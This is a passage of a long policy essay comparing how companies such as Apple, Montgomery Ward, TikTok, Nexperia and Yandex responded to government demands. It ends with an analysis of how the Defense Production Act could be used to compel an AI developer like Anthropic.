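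Apple said at the time that it kept control of the keys and had built no back doors. In 2021 *The New York Times* reported that the keys were in the Chinese data centres, that employees of the state-owned company managed the computers, and that Apple's terms made GCBD a legal party to the customers' data. US law restricts what American companies can give to foreign governments, but these terms let the Chinese authorities send their demands to GCBD, which is not an American company. The newspaper found no proof that the government had used this access to read anyone's data.

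Apple's systems can now open most of what its British and Chinese customers store in iCloud. In Britain, Apple answers warrants that a judicial commissioner has approved, and it can sue the home secretary. In China, a state-linked company operates the service, and Apple has never brought a public challenge to the rules. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* notes that Apple's support pages don't make clear whether mainland customers can turn on ADP.

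Apple had much more to lose in China than in Britain. The region brought in about a fifth of its revenue in 2018, and factories there assembled most of its iPhones. The Chinese government could count on domestic phone makers such as Huawei to replace Apple. In Britain, Apple could withdraw a little-used setting and keep selling phones, but refusing in China would probably have meant giving up iCloud there, and perhaps much more.

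## When the state demands the company itself

Apple kept its iCloud business in China by letting a state-linked company operate it. Sometimes a government goes further and demands control of the whole business, or tells the owners to sell. The best-known American cases are much older than the technology industry, and one involved a mail-order retailer of clothes and farm supplies.

### Soldiers in the chairman's office

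In 1943 Montgomery Ward had 600 stores, 78,000 employees and 30 million customers. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, detested both unions and President Roosevelt's economic policies. In 1942 the National War Labor Board, a federal agency that settled wartime labor disputes, had devised a contract between the company and the union at its main Chicago warehouse. Avery accepted the contract only when Roosevelt personally ordered him to, and refused to renew it when it expired. The union went on strike in April 1944.

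A 1943 law, the War Labor Disputes Act, let the president take over any "plant, mine, or facility" equipped to produce things the war effort needed. Avery's lawyers argued that a retailer did not qualify. But the company had told the government that it was essential to the war, and had received tens of thousands of priority ratings that gave it access to scarce supplies. Attorney General Francis Biddle cited those ratings when he advised Roosevelt that the seizure was legal, according to Waxman and Weitzman's *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (2020). A company that wins favors by calling itself vital to national security gives the government part of its case for a seizure.

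Biddle also argued that in wartime the Constitution gave the president this power without any statute. Roosevelt's order of 25 April cited "the Constitution and laws of the United States", which left him free to rely on either. Two days later Avery refused to get out of his office chair, so Biddle had soldiers carry him out of the building.

The photograph ran on front pages across the country, and the government gave the company back in less than two weeks. It was an election year, and a Gallup poll found that about 60 percent of Americans thought the seizure was a mistake. The seizure had achieved little, because Avery went on managing most of the company by telephone.

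In December another strike broke out, at Ward's stores in Detroit, and the government seized the company's operations in nine cities. Roosevelt said in a statement (American Presidency Project) that the country could not tolerate wartime strikes, including "strikes by employers against their Government". This time the government asked a court to declare the seizure lawful. District Judge Philip Sullivan refused in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945), rejecting both of Biddle's theories. A divided appeals court reversed him, holding that "production" in the 1943 law included handling and transporting goods.

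The war ended before the Supreme Court could rule on the case. The government returned the properties at 11:59 p.m. on 18 October 1945, the day before it filed its response with the Court. In November the justices vacated the appeals court's ruling and had the case dismissed as moot, in *Montgomery Ward & Co., Inc. v. United States* (1945).

The government had a slightly stronger legal basis, and Waxman and Weitzman think it would probably have won in the Supreme Court. Avery could withhold little except his own cooperation, since his stores, stock and staff were all in the United States. Refusing to cooperate had some effect in the first seizure. After he got his company back, he damaged it by halting expansion because he expected a postwar downturn, and Sears pulled far ahead, as the American Heritage Center's *Defiance and Consequences* (2018) recounts.

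### The steel mills and Jackson's three categories

When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, his lawyers copied much of their argument from the Montgomery Ward briefs. But the 1943 law had expired. Its replacement, the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, let the president ask a court to stop a strike for up to 80 days but did not let him seize anything, so Truman had to rely on his powers under the Constitution.

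In practice little changed at the mills. Charles Sawyer, the commerce secretary, told the presidents of the steel companies to keep running the mills as managers for the United States. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled for them by six votes to three. The majority held that the president needed authority from either Congress or the Constitution, and had it from neither. Congress had considered giving him a seizure power in 1947 and had decided against it.

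Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion than on the majority's. Jackson, who had taken a broad view of presidential power as Roosevelt's attorney general, sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done about them.

| What Congress has done | How strong the president's position is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the action | Strongest: the president has his own powers plus any that Congress can give him | Roosevelt's seizure of Montgomery Ward, as the appeals court read the 1943 law |
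| Neither authorized nor forbidden it | Uncertain: Jackson called this "a zone of twilight" | The suspension of Americans' claims against Iran in 1981, which the Supreme Court upheld because Congress had long tolerated such settlements |
| Forbidden it, openly or by implication | Weakest: the president has only those powers that Congress cannot take away | Truman's seizure of the steel mills |

Most of the argument in a real case is about which of Jackson's three categories applies. Congress never passed a law saying that presidents may not seize steel mills. Jackson inferred the prohibition from the other procedures Congress had chosen, much as Judge Orenstein later inferred from CALEA that Congress had not meant to let courts compel Apple's help. A judge less willing to draw that inference could have put Truman in the middle category, where the president's power is uncertain and he might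 have won.

The steel companies, which could not have hidden their mills, had the stronger legal basis and needed nothing else. But *Youngstown* limits only what a president can do without Congress. If Congress had passed a seizure law the next day, the ruling would have given the companies little help. It also did not settle the labor dispute, and the workers went on strike for 53 days once the government returned the mills.

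### TikTok, with and without Congress

Government actions against TikTok have fallen at both ends of Jackson's scale. In August 2020 President Trump used an emergency powers law to prohibit transactions with its Chinese owner, ByteDance. The prohibitions went beyond what the law allowed, and federal courts blocked them before they took effect. Trump also ordered ByteDance to sell its American business. ByteDance sued, and the Biden administration spent two years negotiating a security agreement with it before deciding that the company's proposal was not good enough.

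In April 2024 Congress passed a law that named ByteDance and TikTok. It banned American companies from distributing or updating the app after 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance gave up control. For a sale to qualify, the president had to find that it ended any operating relationship with ByteDance, including "any cooperation" on the algorithm that recommends videos. TikTok told the courts that it could not make such a sale in the 270 days allowed, and the government did not dispute this.

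TikTok argued that the law violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court upheld it in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), a week after hearing the case and with no dissents. The Court doubted that a rule about who controls a company regulates speech directly, and said TikTok had found no case that treated one that way. It assumed that the First Amendment applied anyway, but found the law justified because China could use its control of ByteDance to collect data on 170 million Americans. The government needed only a reasonable inference that China might do this, not proof that it had, because courts give substantial weight to Congress's predictions about national security.

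That reasoning makes it harder for a company to defeat a forced sale with a free-speech argument. An American company could still distinguish its case, because the Court relied heavily on ByteDance's ties to a foreign government and said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need "a distinct inquiry".

TikTok shut down in the United States on the night of 18 January. It came back within a day, after Trump, who was about to return to office, promised not to enforce the ban. He then paused enforcement repeatedly for a year, although the law allowed only one extension of up to 90 days. Under Jackson's reasoning, Trump's legal authority for the pauses was weak because Congress had set the deadline. But the companies with the most at stake benefited from the pauses and had no reason to sue.

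### What China's export rules did to the sale

ByteDance owned the algorithm, and its engineers developed and maintained it in China. In late August 2020, weeks after Trump's first order, the Chinese government added personalized recommendation technology to the list of exports that need a licence, so ByteDance could not legally sell the algorithm to an American buyer without Beijing's permission. In its lawsuit over the 2024 law, ByteDance said China had made clear that it would refuse.

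The export rule in effect let ByteDance say truthfully that it could not hand over what the US government demanded, just as Apple could after it redesigned the iPhone. Unlike Apple, which had chosen this limit itself, ByteDance now depended on a second government with its own interests. TikTok had become a bargaining chip for both governments, and when Trump announced new tariffs on China in April 2025, Beijing withheld its approval of a deal that had been close.

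They agreed on a framework that September. A Chinese official said it included licensing the algorithm, so ByteDance would not have to sell it. The sale closed in January 2026. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX together own 45 percent of the new American company, and affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold almost a third, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). ByteDance keeps just under 20 percent. The new company is responsible for Americans' data, content moderation and the security of the algorithm, which it licenses from ByteDance. Search Engine Journal's *TikTok US Deal Closes After Years Of Regulatory Uncertainty* reported that the new company's seven-member board has an American majority.

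A licence is hard to reconcile with a law that ruled out any cooperation on the algorithm. But the law leaves that judgment to the president, and Trump had declared in September that the deal qualified. The US government had by far the stronger legal basis and won in court, yet it settled for less than the law required. Without the algorithm, the buyers would have had a famous name and many users but a much worse product.

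### Nexperia comes apart

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes cheap, basic chips that cars use by the hundred in their lights, airbags and brakes. Its factories in Germany and Britain make the silicon wafers, and a plant in China assembles most of them into finished chips. The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia in 2018 for $3.6 billion (Associated Press, 2025).

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act against Nexperia, the first use of the act since it came into force in 1952. He said that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controlled Wingtech, had been improperly moving money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity. The order let him block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia or Europe's supply of chips, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs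 invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Ordinary production could continue, and Wingtech remained Nexperia's owner.

At almost the same time, some of Nexperia's board members went to the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles disputes within companies. It suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote, and put all but one of the shares under an administrator. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says the two interventions were completely separate. The court also says that the minister's order played no part in its decision, and that the shares remain the property of Wingtech's subsidiary (Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*). The two measures were legally separate but had much the same effect, and Wingtech has had to fight them in separate proceedings.

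The US had put Wingtech on a trade blacklist in 2024, and on 29 September 2025 it extended such restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Court documents show that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Zhang would probably have to leave if Nexperia wanted an exemption.

China responded within days by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Carmakers began to run short of chips, and Honda cut production in North America. After Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of October, China agreed to let exports resume. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order after seven weeks, calling the move "a constructive step".

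The court's measures stayed in force, and the company split in two. The Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant, the Chinese unit complained, and each began building a supply chain that did not depend on the other. By November 2026, the officials the court had put in charge were saying that Wingtech in effect controlled the Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace the Chinese subsidiaries.

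Each side of the Nexperia dispute has now won a court order. In August 2026 a court in Dongguan, where the Chinese plant is, froze Nexperia's stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries, worth about €274 million, in a case where Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan in damages (Evertiq's *Chinese court freezes Nexperia assets worth €270 million* (2026)). Nexperia has started its own $2 billion claim in Amsterdam. On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to drop some of its claims in Dongguan and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business, with fines that Wingtech puts at up to €300 million in total. Wingtech says the ruling has no legal effect in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)).

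The officials are now looking for investors to take a minority or majority stake. Wingtech says the officials proposed that it keep the Chinese companies and give up control of everything else, which it calls expropriation. The officials deny that they are trying to expropriate anyone or preparing to sell a majority stake.

The Dutch authorities have the stronger legal basis in the Netherlands, where a statute and a court order support them, although Wingtech has challenged both. Wingtech has the advantage in China because it could withhold the Dongguan plant, its staff and their knowledge of how to finish the chips, all of which were beyond the reach of the Dutch order. It also had help from the Chinese government, which imposed the export ban that led the minister to suspend his order. A company could not have imposed such a ban on its own.

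### Yandex sells at half price

Yandex ran Russia's largest search engine and other services including taxis, food delivery and maps. Its parent company was Dutch and its shares traded in New York. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Yandex sold its news service to the owner of VKontakte, the social network that Pavel Durov had lost. The European Union sanctioned Yandex's co-founder, Arkady Volozh, who was living in Israel and in 2023 called the invasion "barbaric". By then the parent company was looking for a way to leave Russia.

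Foreign owners from countries that Russia calls "unfriendly", which include the Netherlands, needed a government commission's approval to sell a Russian business, and had to sell it for no more than half its market value. They also risked losing control of the business without payment, as Danone and Carlsberg had in July 2023, when the Kremlin put their Russian subsidiaries under state management.

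In February 2024 the parent company agreed to sell all its Russian businesses for 475 billion roubles, then about $5.2 billion, after the compulsory discount. The buyers were a group of Russian managers and investors, including a fund linked to the oil company Lukoil. They paid about half in cash and the rest in the parent company's own shares. The sale closed that July and included businesses that produced about 95 percent of the group's revenue.

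The owners kept four young businesses outside Russia: an AI cloud service called Nebius, a data-labelling company, a self-driving car developer and a coding school. They also kept a data centre in Finland and more than a thousand employees, many of them engineers who had left Russia after the invasion. The parent company renamed itself Nebius Group. In September 2025 it signed a $17.4 billion contract to supply Microsoft with computing power.

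Nobody challenged the Russian government's legal basis, because there was no independent court to hear the case. Russia wrote the rules, and the owners could accept the price or risk getting nothing. They could withhold only what had already left the country. This turned out remarkably well for the investors, but it didn't help Yandex's Russian users, whose searches, taxi rides and email accounts stayed with a company that the Kremlin could now pressure more easily.

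### What the owners kept

The governments in these disputes wanted temporary control of a company or a change of owner, and none ended up owning the company. The four tests still apply, with control of the company as what it would withhold.

| Case | Did the owners keep control? | Did the result last? | What did it cost? | Effect on other companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery Ward | Not during the second seizure, of almost ten months | Yes, they got it back for good | Control for most of 1945 | None in law |
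| Steel companies | Yes, after eight weeks | Yes | Legal fees | Much better against a president acting alone |
| TikTok | No, but they kept the algorithm and almost 20 percent | So far | Most of the American business; users lost the app for less than a day | Worse |
| Nexperia | Only of the Chinese half | Still in dispute | The European half; carmakers lost production | Unclear, though a forgotten law is back in use |
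| Yandex | Only of a small part outside Russia | Yes | At least half the value of what they sold | None: the discount already applied to others |

The government could seize Montgomery Ward's stores and the steel companies' mills, so what happened to the owners depended on judges and public opinion. ByteDance, Wingtech and Yandex's owners each kept something valuable in another country, which limited what they lost.

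A company that wanted to copy them would have to move early, and moving can provoke the government. Karremans said he acted because technology was leaving Nexperia. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), his order prohibited any change to the company's assets, intellectual property, activities or staff for a year. Even with the order suspended, Nexperia must still tell the minister about transfers, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention*. Yandex's engineers had left Russia before anyone agreed on a price. Under an order like the Dutch one, Yandex could not have moved its staff or technology without the minister's consent.

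## How often companies comply, and what separates success from failure

Apple, Lavabit and Yandex made news because they responded to government demands in unusual ways. The press rarely reports routine compliance, so the famous cases make refusal seem more common than it is.

### Routine compliance

Many technology companies publish transparency reports, which are half-yearly counts of the government requests they receive. The reports from Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (*Government Requests for Customer Data Report*) cover July to December 2025. The number of requests to Meta, Facebook's owner, comes from its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), and the share it answered comes from Voronoi, a site that charts public data.

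| Company and type of request | Period | Requests | Some data disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, accounts | July–December 2025 | 32,240 | 84% |
| Apple, devices | July–December 2025 | 29,948 | 68% |
| Microsoft, consumers | July–December 2025 | 27,412 | 66% |
| Microsoft, organisations | July–December 2025 | 190 | 49% |
| Meta | January–June 2025 | 374,516 | 79% |
| OpenAI, without emergencies | July–December 2025 | 299 | 70% |
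| Anthropic | July–December 2025 | 22 | 41% |

Google's rates were in the same range a decade ago. In the second half of 2015, it disclosed data in response to 64 percent of 40,677 requests, according to The Washington Times (2016). *Developments in the Law* (2018), the *Harvard Law Review* survey that includes *Cooperation or Resistance?*, reports a rate of about 80 percent for both Google and Twitter on US requests in early 2017.

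When a company reports disclosing "some data," it may have handed over a name or a whole mailbox. Microsoft disclosed the content of messages or files in 5 percent of consumer requests, while Apple did so in 31 percent of account requests. Some requests produce nothing because the company has no data to give. Microsoft rejected about a fifth of consumer requests and found no data for another 13 percent. Apple challenged or rejected 13 percent of account requests, usually on grounds such as vagueness or a missing legal basis. If the police then send a corrected version, Apple counts it as a new request, so some of these rejections only delayed disclosure.

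Apple's compliance also varies by country. It gave data in 91 percent of account requests from the United States, 88 percent of those from Britain and from mainland China, and 21 percent of those from India. Apple provided content such as photos, email or backups in 293 of 441 requests from mainland China, where a state-linked company runs iCloud.

AI developers still receive few requests, but the number is growing quickly. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 766 non-emergency requests in the first half of 2026, more than two and a half times the number in the previous six months.

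### Demands outside the main counts

Companies must report American national security demands separately and in ranges. Apple received between 500 and 999 orders for content under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in the second half of 2025, covering at least 77,500 accounts. By comparison, the 32,240 ordinary account requests it received from governments worldwide specified 95,241 accounts. Apple does not publish how many of the FISA orders it challenged.

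Some demands have no category of their own in companies' reports. Apple reports on 17 kinds of request, and none of them covers an order to change a product, like the British notice about iCloud. According to 9to5Mac, Senator Ron Wyden revealed in late 2023 that Apple and Google had been giving governments data about push notifications, the alerts that apps send to phones. Apple had been counting these requests under other headings.

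The reports also contain little about objections that companies make in private. In September 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) sent Meta subpoenas for the identities of people who ran accounts tracking its agents in Pennsylvania. Meta replied that ICE lacked the legal authority. It then told the users that it would comply unless they went to court within ten days, according to Techdirt's *Some Tech Companies Have Privately Pushed Back On ICE Subpoenas* (2026). The users sued with the ACLU's help, and ICE withdrew the subpoenas.

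Reddit objected to three similar subpoenas in the second half of 2025, and the authorities withdrew those too. It resisted four more, from grand juries, in the first half of 2026, but the public learned of them only in November, according to *Reddit resisted giving users' personal data to the U.S. government* (Whittaker, 2026). *A List of ICE Subpoenas to Tech Companies* (Trujillo, 2026) warns that any list is probably incomplete, because these subpoenas usually become public only when a user sues or a company chooses to mention them. A gag order can prevent both, and 77 percent of the US requests to Meta in early 2025 came with one.

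### Quiet cooperation

In June 2013, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* published slides that Edward Snowden had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA). The slides described a programme called PRISM and listed nine companies that had joined it, from Microsoft in 2007 to Apple in 2012. They said the NSA collected data directly from the companies' servers, which the companies denied. A federal oversight board explained in 2014 that the government sends a company an identifier, such as a foreigner's email address, and the company must hand over the messages to and from it. The companies were obeying legal orders that they could not discuss. Of the nine, only Yahoo is known to have fought such orders in court before complying.

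AT&T went further than the law required. *NSA Spying Relies on AT&T's "Extreme Willingness to Help"*, a 2015 Scientific American article, quotes NSA documents praising the company. AT&T installed surveillance equipment in at least 17 of its American internet hubs and helped the agency carry out a court order to wiretap the United Nations headquarters, according to PBS's *How AT&T Helped the NSA Spy on Millions*. The company said it did not volunteer information to investigators, except when someone's life was in danger. But in late 2001 it began giving the NSA calls and emails under a programme that President George W. Bush had authorized without warrants. Customers sued AT&T and other carriers, and in 2008 Congress gave the companies retroactive immunity.

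Yahoo fought a government order in 2007 but complied with one in 2015. Reuters reported in 2016 that Yahoo had secretly built software to search all its customers' incoming mail for information that US intelligence officials specified. Yahoo's security team found the program and at first thought hackers had installed it. Alex Stamos, the head of security, left the company over it. Yahoo called the report misleading. According to Reuters, executives had complied partly because they expected to lose in court. If so, the 2008 ruling against Yahoo was still deterring the company seven years later.

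Qwest, a telephone company based in Denver, is the best-known exception from the years after the September 2001 attacks. In 2006 *USA Today* reported that the NSA had asked the big carriers for customers' call records, and that Qwest had declined because the agency would not seek court approval. The newspaper later said it could not confirm that two of the other carriers had agreed to take part.

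Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive until 2002, claimed that the NSA had retaliated against the company for refusing an improper request. In court papers unsealed in 2007, he said that he had turned the agency down in February 2001, months before the September 11 attacks, and that it had then cut Qwest out of a valuable contract. By then, a jury had convicted him of insider trading over $52 million of share sales. The judge kept his classified evidence out of the trial, and no court decided whether the NSA had retaliated. Qwest had overstated its revenue, so prosecutors had reason to investigate its executives regardless of any dispute with the NSA. Even if the NSA did retaliate, Nacchio could still have sold the shares illegally.

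### The cases compared

The table applies the four tests to Qwest and the main cases from the earlier sections. It lists legal fees only where a company paid little else.

| Company and demand | Strategy | Government's next move | Withheld? | Lasted? | Main cost | Effect on other companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwest, call records | Refused privately | Went to other carriers | Yes | As far as anyone knows | Disputed loss of contracts | None |
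| Yahoo, secret directives | Litigated | Sought escalating fines | For about six months | No | Threat of fines | Worse |
| Microsoft, emails in Ireland | Litigated | Changed the law | Until the law changed | No | Legal fees | Better for under two years |
| Apple, San Bernardino iPhone | Litigated | Hired a contractor | Yes | Yes | Legal fees | None in law |
| Twitter, Trump's account | Litigated | Obtained a fine | No | No | $350,000 | Worse |
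| Signal, users' records | Design | Asked for less | Yes | Yes | Legal work | None |
| WhatsApp, messages in Brazil | Design | Blocked the app, jailed an executive | Yes | So far | Brief blocks | Undecided |
| WhatsApp, tracing in India | Design, then litigated | Defended the rule | Yes | So far | Legal fees | Undecided |
| Lavabit, encryption keys | Shut down | Defended the contempt finding | Most of the data | Yes | The business | Key question left open |
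| Apple, iCloud in Britain | Withdrew a feature, litigated | Narrowed the notice | Only for users abroad | Undecided | British users' protection | Undecided |
| Google, censorship in China | Left in part | Blocked its other services | Yes | Yes | Most of its Chinese users | None |
| BlackBerry, Pakistan | Threatened to leave | Rescinded the order | Yes | Yes | Little | None known |
| Signal, scanning in Britain | Threatened to leave | Kept the power but did not use it | Yes | So far | None | Better for now |
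| Telegram, keys in Russia | Ran the company from abroad | Blocked it, relented, then slowed it | Yes | So far | Worse service in Russia | A European ruling to cite |
| Montgomery Ward, control | Disobeyed, litigated | Seized it twice | No | It got the company back | Control for most of 1945 | None in law |
| Steel companies, control | Litigated | Returned the mills | Yes, after eight weeks | Yes | Legal fees | Much better |
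| TikTok, change of owner | Litigated, bargained | Passed a law, brokered a sale | In part | So far | Most of the US business | Worse |
| Nexperia, control | Litigated, with China's help | Suspended its order | In part | In dispute | The European half | Unclear |
| Yandex, sale to Russians | Sold and left | Dictated the discount | A small part | Yes | At least half the value sold | None |

In ten of the 19 cases, the company withheld everything the government wanted. Six of those ten companies succeeded because they had built products that made compliance impossible. In the five disputes over who would own or run a company, only the steel companies kept everything, and they did so with a legal argument. Theirs is also the only one of the 19 cases that won lasting legal protection for other companies.

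### Conditions that seem to matter

The steel companies won because Truman had no statute to rely on. Microsoft also found a gap in the government's legal authority, but Congress closed it. Such a gap is most useful against officials who cannot get a new law. Companies do not always need one. BlackBerry kept its enterprise service closed to Pakistan without winning any legal argument there.

Public knowledge of the demand helped Apple in Britain, where the government narrowed its notice after American officials objected. But Reddit got subpoenas withdrawn without any publicity, possibly because officials did not want a judge to rule on them, a concern they would have whether or not the public knew.

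Size saved WhatsApp in Brazil but did not help TikTok in the US Supreme Court. A large company also has more offices, staff and revenue that a government can threaten.

The evidence is less clear on whether being hard to replace helps a company. When Nexperia's chips stopped leaving China, carmakers cut production and the Dutch minister suspended his order. But Truman seized the steel mills because he thought the war effort could not do without them. Qwest was easy to replace, and the NSA could leave it alone because other carriers were cooperating. That made it easier for Qwest to refuse, but its refusal did less for people who were not its customers.

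ByteDance kept its algorithm partly because the US government could get it only from ByteDance, and only with Beijing's permission. In the San Bernardino case, Apple benefited because the FBI did have another way in. A contractor unlocked the iPhone, which spared Apple a ruling it might have lost. A workaround makes it easier for a government to stop pressing a company, but users lose the privacy the company was defending.

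Companies have succeeded most often when they truly lacked the technical ability to comply, and Signal is the clearest example. It did not help Apple in Britain, where the notice sought to end that inability, or Proton, once the Swiss authorities ordered it to start keeping logs.

### Why the sample is skewed

Companies succeeded in ten of the 19 cases, but these cases are not typical. They come from more than 80 years and several countries, while Meta alone received 374,516 requests in six months. Journalists and historians notice companies that fight, and courts publish opinions only when someone has objected, so the table leaves out companies that complied at once or considered refusing and decided against it.

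Secrecy distorts the record by hiding both defeats and successes. Yahoo's name stayed secret for almost five years after it lost in 2008, and other companies may have lost in the same court without being publicly identified. *Lawsuit says feds are abusing the grand jury process* (Marx, 2026) describes a newly unsealed challenge to subpoenas that sought the identities of ICE's critics from Bluesky, X and Meta. Quiet successes like Reddit's are also easy to miss. When a company describes its own victory, as BlackBerry did in Pakistan, the government may never give its version.

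There are also too few cases to separate the effects of the six conditions. In 2016, Apple had enormous resources and worldwide publicity, while the government relied on a weak statute and could hire a hacker. We can't tell how the case would have ended if one of these had been missing. The six conditions are therefore more useful for raising questions about a new dispute than for predicting who will win.

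Alan Rozenshtein's *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018) is the best-known academic account of corporate resistance. The term refers to companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook, which hold so much of people's communication that government surveillance depends on their cooperation. Rozenshtein writes that these companies restrain surveillance by insisting on procedure, encrypting more, and rallying the public and legislators against it.

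Rozenshtein also argues that resistance brings other parts of government into decisions that police and intelligence agencies would otherwise make alone. Microsoft's case fits this well, since its refusal ended with Congress rewriting the law. Yahoo's 2008 case fits less well, because the judges it brought in met in secret and sided with the government.

His article explains how companies resist but does not measure how often they succeed. He attributes their resistance to financial and ideological incentives, which may explain why AT&T behaved so differently. AT&T's customers could not see what it was doing for the NSA, and few of them chose a phone company for its privacy.

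## The powers a US government could use on an AI developer

AT&T gave the NSA more help than the law required, so the agency had little need to force it. The government needs a legal power to compel an unwilling AI developer. Both the Biden and Trump administrations have turned to the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, soon after the Korean War began.

The original act had seven titles, with powers that ranged from wage controls to limits on consumer loans. In 1953 Congress renewed only three of them and let the power to requisition property expire, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Of the three that remain, Title VII covers information gathering and agreements with industry, Title III covers loans, purchases and subsidies, and Title I lets the president give companies orders.

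### Reports and voluntary agreements

In October 2023, President Biden used Title VII of the Defense Production Act in an executive order that required AI developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any model was then known to have used. Developers had to describe the training, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the Commerce Department never finished a rule that would have made the reporting routine.

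Title VII lets the government collect information it needs to administer the act, and agencies had mostly used it to survey defense suppliers. Republicans called Biden's order under Title VII overreach (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*), but no court ruled on the question. The order did not make any company supply or change a model, but officials would have learned from it which models existed and who held the weights, which they would need to know before demanding more.

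Title VII also lets the president bring competing companies together to agree on joint plans, and protects them from antitrust suits over what they do under those plans. The president must first find that conditions may threaten the national defense. Trump made such a finding on 11 June 2026 in a memorandum to Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The memorandum was about munitions, but AI developers that wanted to coordinate on safety could use the same protection.

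On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot impose new duties on private companies without a statute behind it, a limit the Supreme Court enforced against Truman in *Youngstown*. An accord depends on the companies' consent, so a company that regrets signing has no order to challenge in court.

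Voluntary promises can also lead to legal requirements. In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the Biden White House that they would test their models and share information about risks. Three months later, Biden's order required them to report test results.

### Faster access to the same model

Title I of the Defense Production Act gives the president two powers. The first is the rated order, which the Pentagon uses about 300,000 times a year. If an AI developer were short of computing capacity, a rated order would require it to run the military's requests before those of its commercial customers. The act protects the developer from lawsuits from those customers over the delay.

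Rozenshtein considers this authority well established, and an AI developer would have little chance of defeating such an order. A developer uses the same chips to serve customers and to train new models, so a large enough order could slow its research.

The other power goes further, letting the president make a company accept a contract it does not want and allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary for national defense. During the Korean War the government used allocation to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories. James Baker, a former chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces, has found that the government has hardly used allocation since. Few judges have had to interpret the broad wording.

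### The same model without usage restrictions

In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, whose contract barred the military from using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The threat raised the question of whether Claude without those restrictions is the same product.

The government can argue that the Pentagon would be asking for something Anthropic already sells, because only the contract would change, not the model's weights or abilities. On that view, the president's power to allocate services on conditions of his choosing would let him replace the company's conditions with his own.

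Anthropic can answer that the restrictions are part of the service it sells and that it offers nobody a version without them. If the government is asking for a new product, it needs a clearer statute. Baker acknowledges that some agencies think they can force a company to accept contracts for things it does not normally make, but argues that Congress would have said so if it had intended to give them that power.

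Commerce Department regulations let a company reject a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", or one from a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". But the company must treat its customers alike, so a developer that had already dropped a restriction for one customer would have trouble insisting on it with the Pentagon. The department can also direct a company to accept an order that these rules would otherwise let it refuse, so the rules are a useful defence against a procurement officer but a much weaker one against a president.

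Another of these exceptions lets a supplier reject an order for an item it makes only for its own use, if it has sold none in the previous two years. A developer could cite it to refuse an order for a model it has never released, though the Commerce Department could override that too.

Courts have also become less willing to find sweeping powers in vague wording. Under the major questions doctrine, judges expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives the executive a power of great economic or political importance. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court used the doctrine when it struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs in early 2026. He adds that the doctrine has less force against the DPA, because Congress plainly meant that law to let presidents direct industry. He thinks the broad allocation wording slightly favors the government in this dispute.

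Anthropic could also point out that Congress gave the president the allocation power to divide up scarce goods. The Pentagon could already buy as much Claude as it liked, and its complaint was that it lacked permission to use the model in certain ways. A judge who read only the words of the clause would probably accept that "conditions" on the supply of copper include the ethical terms of a software contract, but one who also considered the clause's history might not.

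### A retrained model

Developers train models to refuse some requests, so a model supplied without usage restrictions in its contract might still refuse a military request. The government could respond by ordering the developer to retrain it.

The government has a textual argument, since the DPA defines services to include developing critical technology. But a retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the rule on items not supplied fits it well. The demand would also resemble the FBI's attempt to make Apple write GovtOS. The government would have a stronger statute this time, because the DPA expressly allows compulsion, while the All Writs Act only fills gaps in other laws. Judge Orenstein's concern about making a company do work it finds offensive would still apply.

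The developer could also argue that its training choices are speech. Apple made a similar argument about GovtOS, but training a model how to answer moral and political questions looks more like editing than writing GovtOS would have. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some decisions about what an algorithm shows people as protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. No court has decided whether it covers training a model.

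An order to retrain a model would also be hard to enforce. The people who know how to do it work for the developer, and they could quit. If they stayed and did the work badly, officials might struggle to tell reluctance from an ordinary engineering problem. So a government that wanted a different model might prefer to take a copy of the weights and have its own staff or a rival company retrain it.

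### What refusing an order costs

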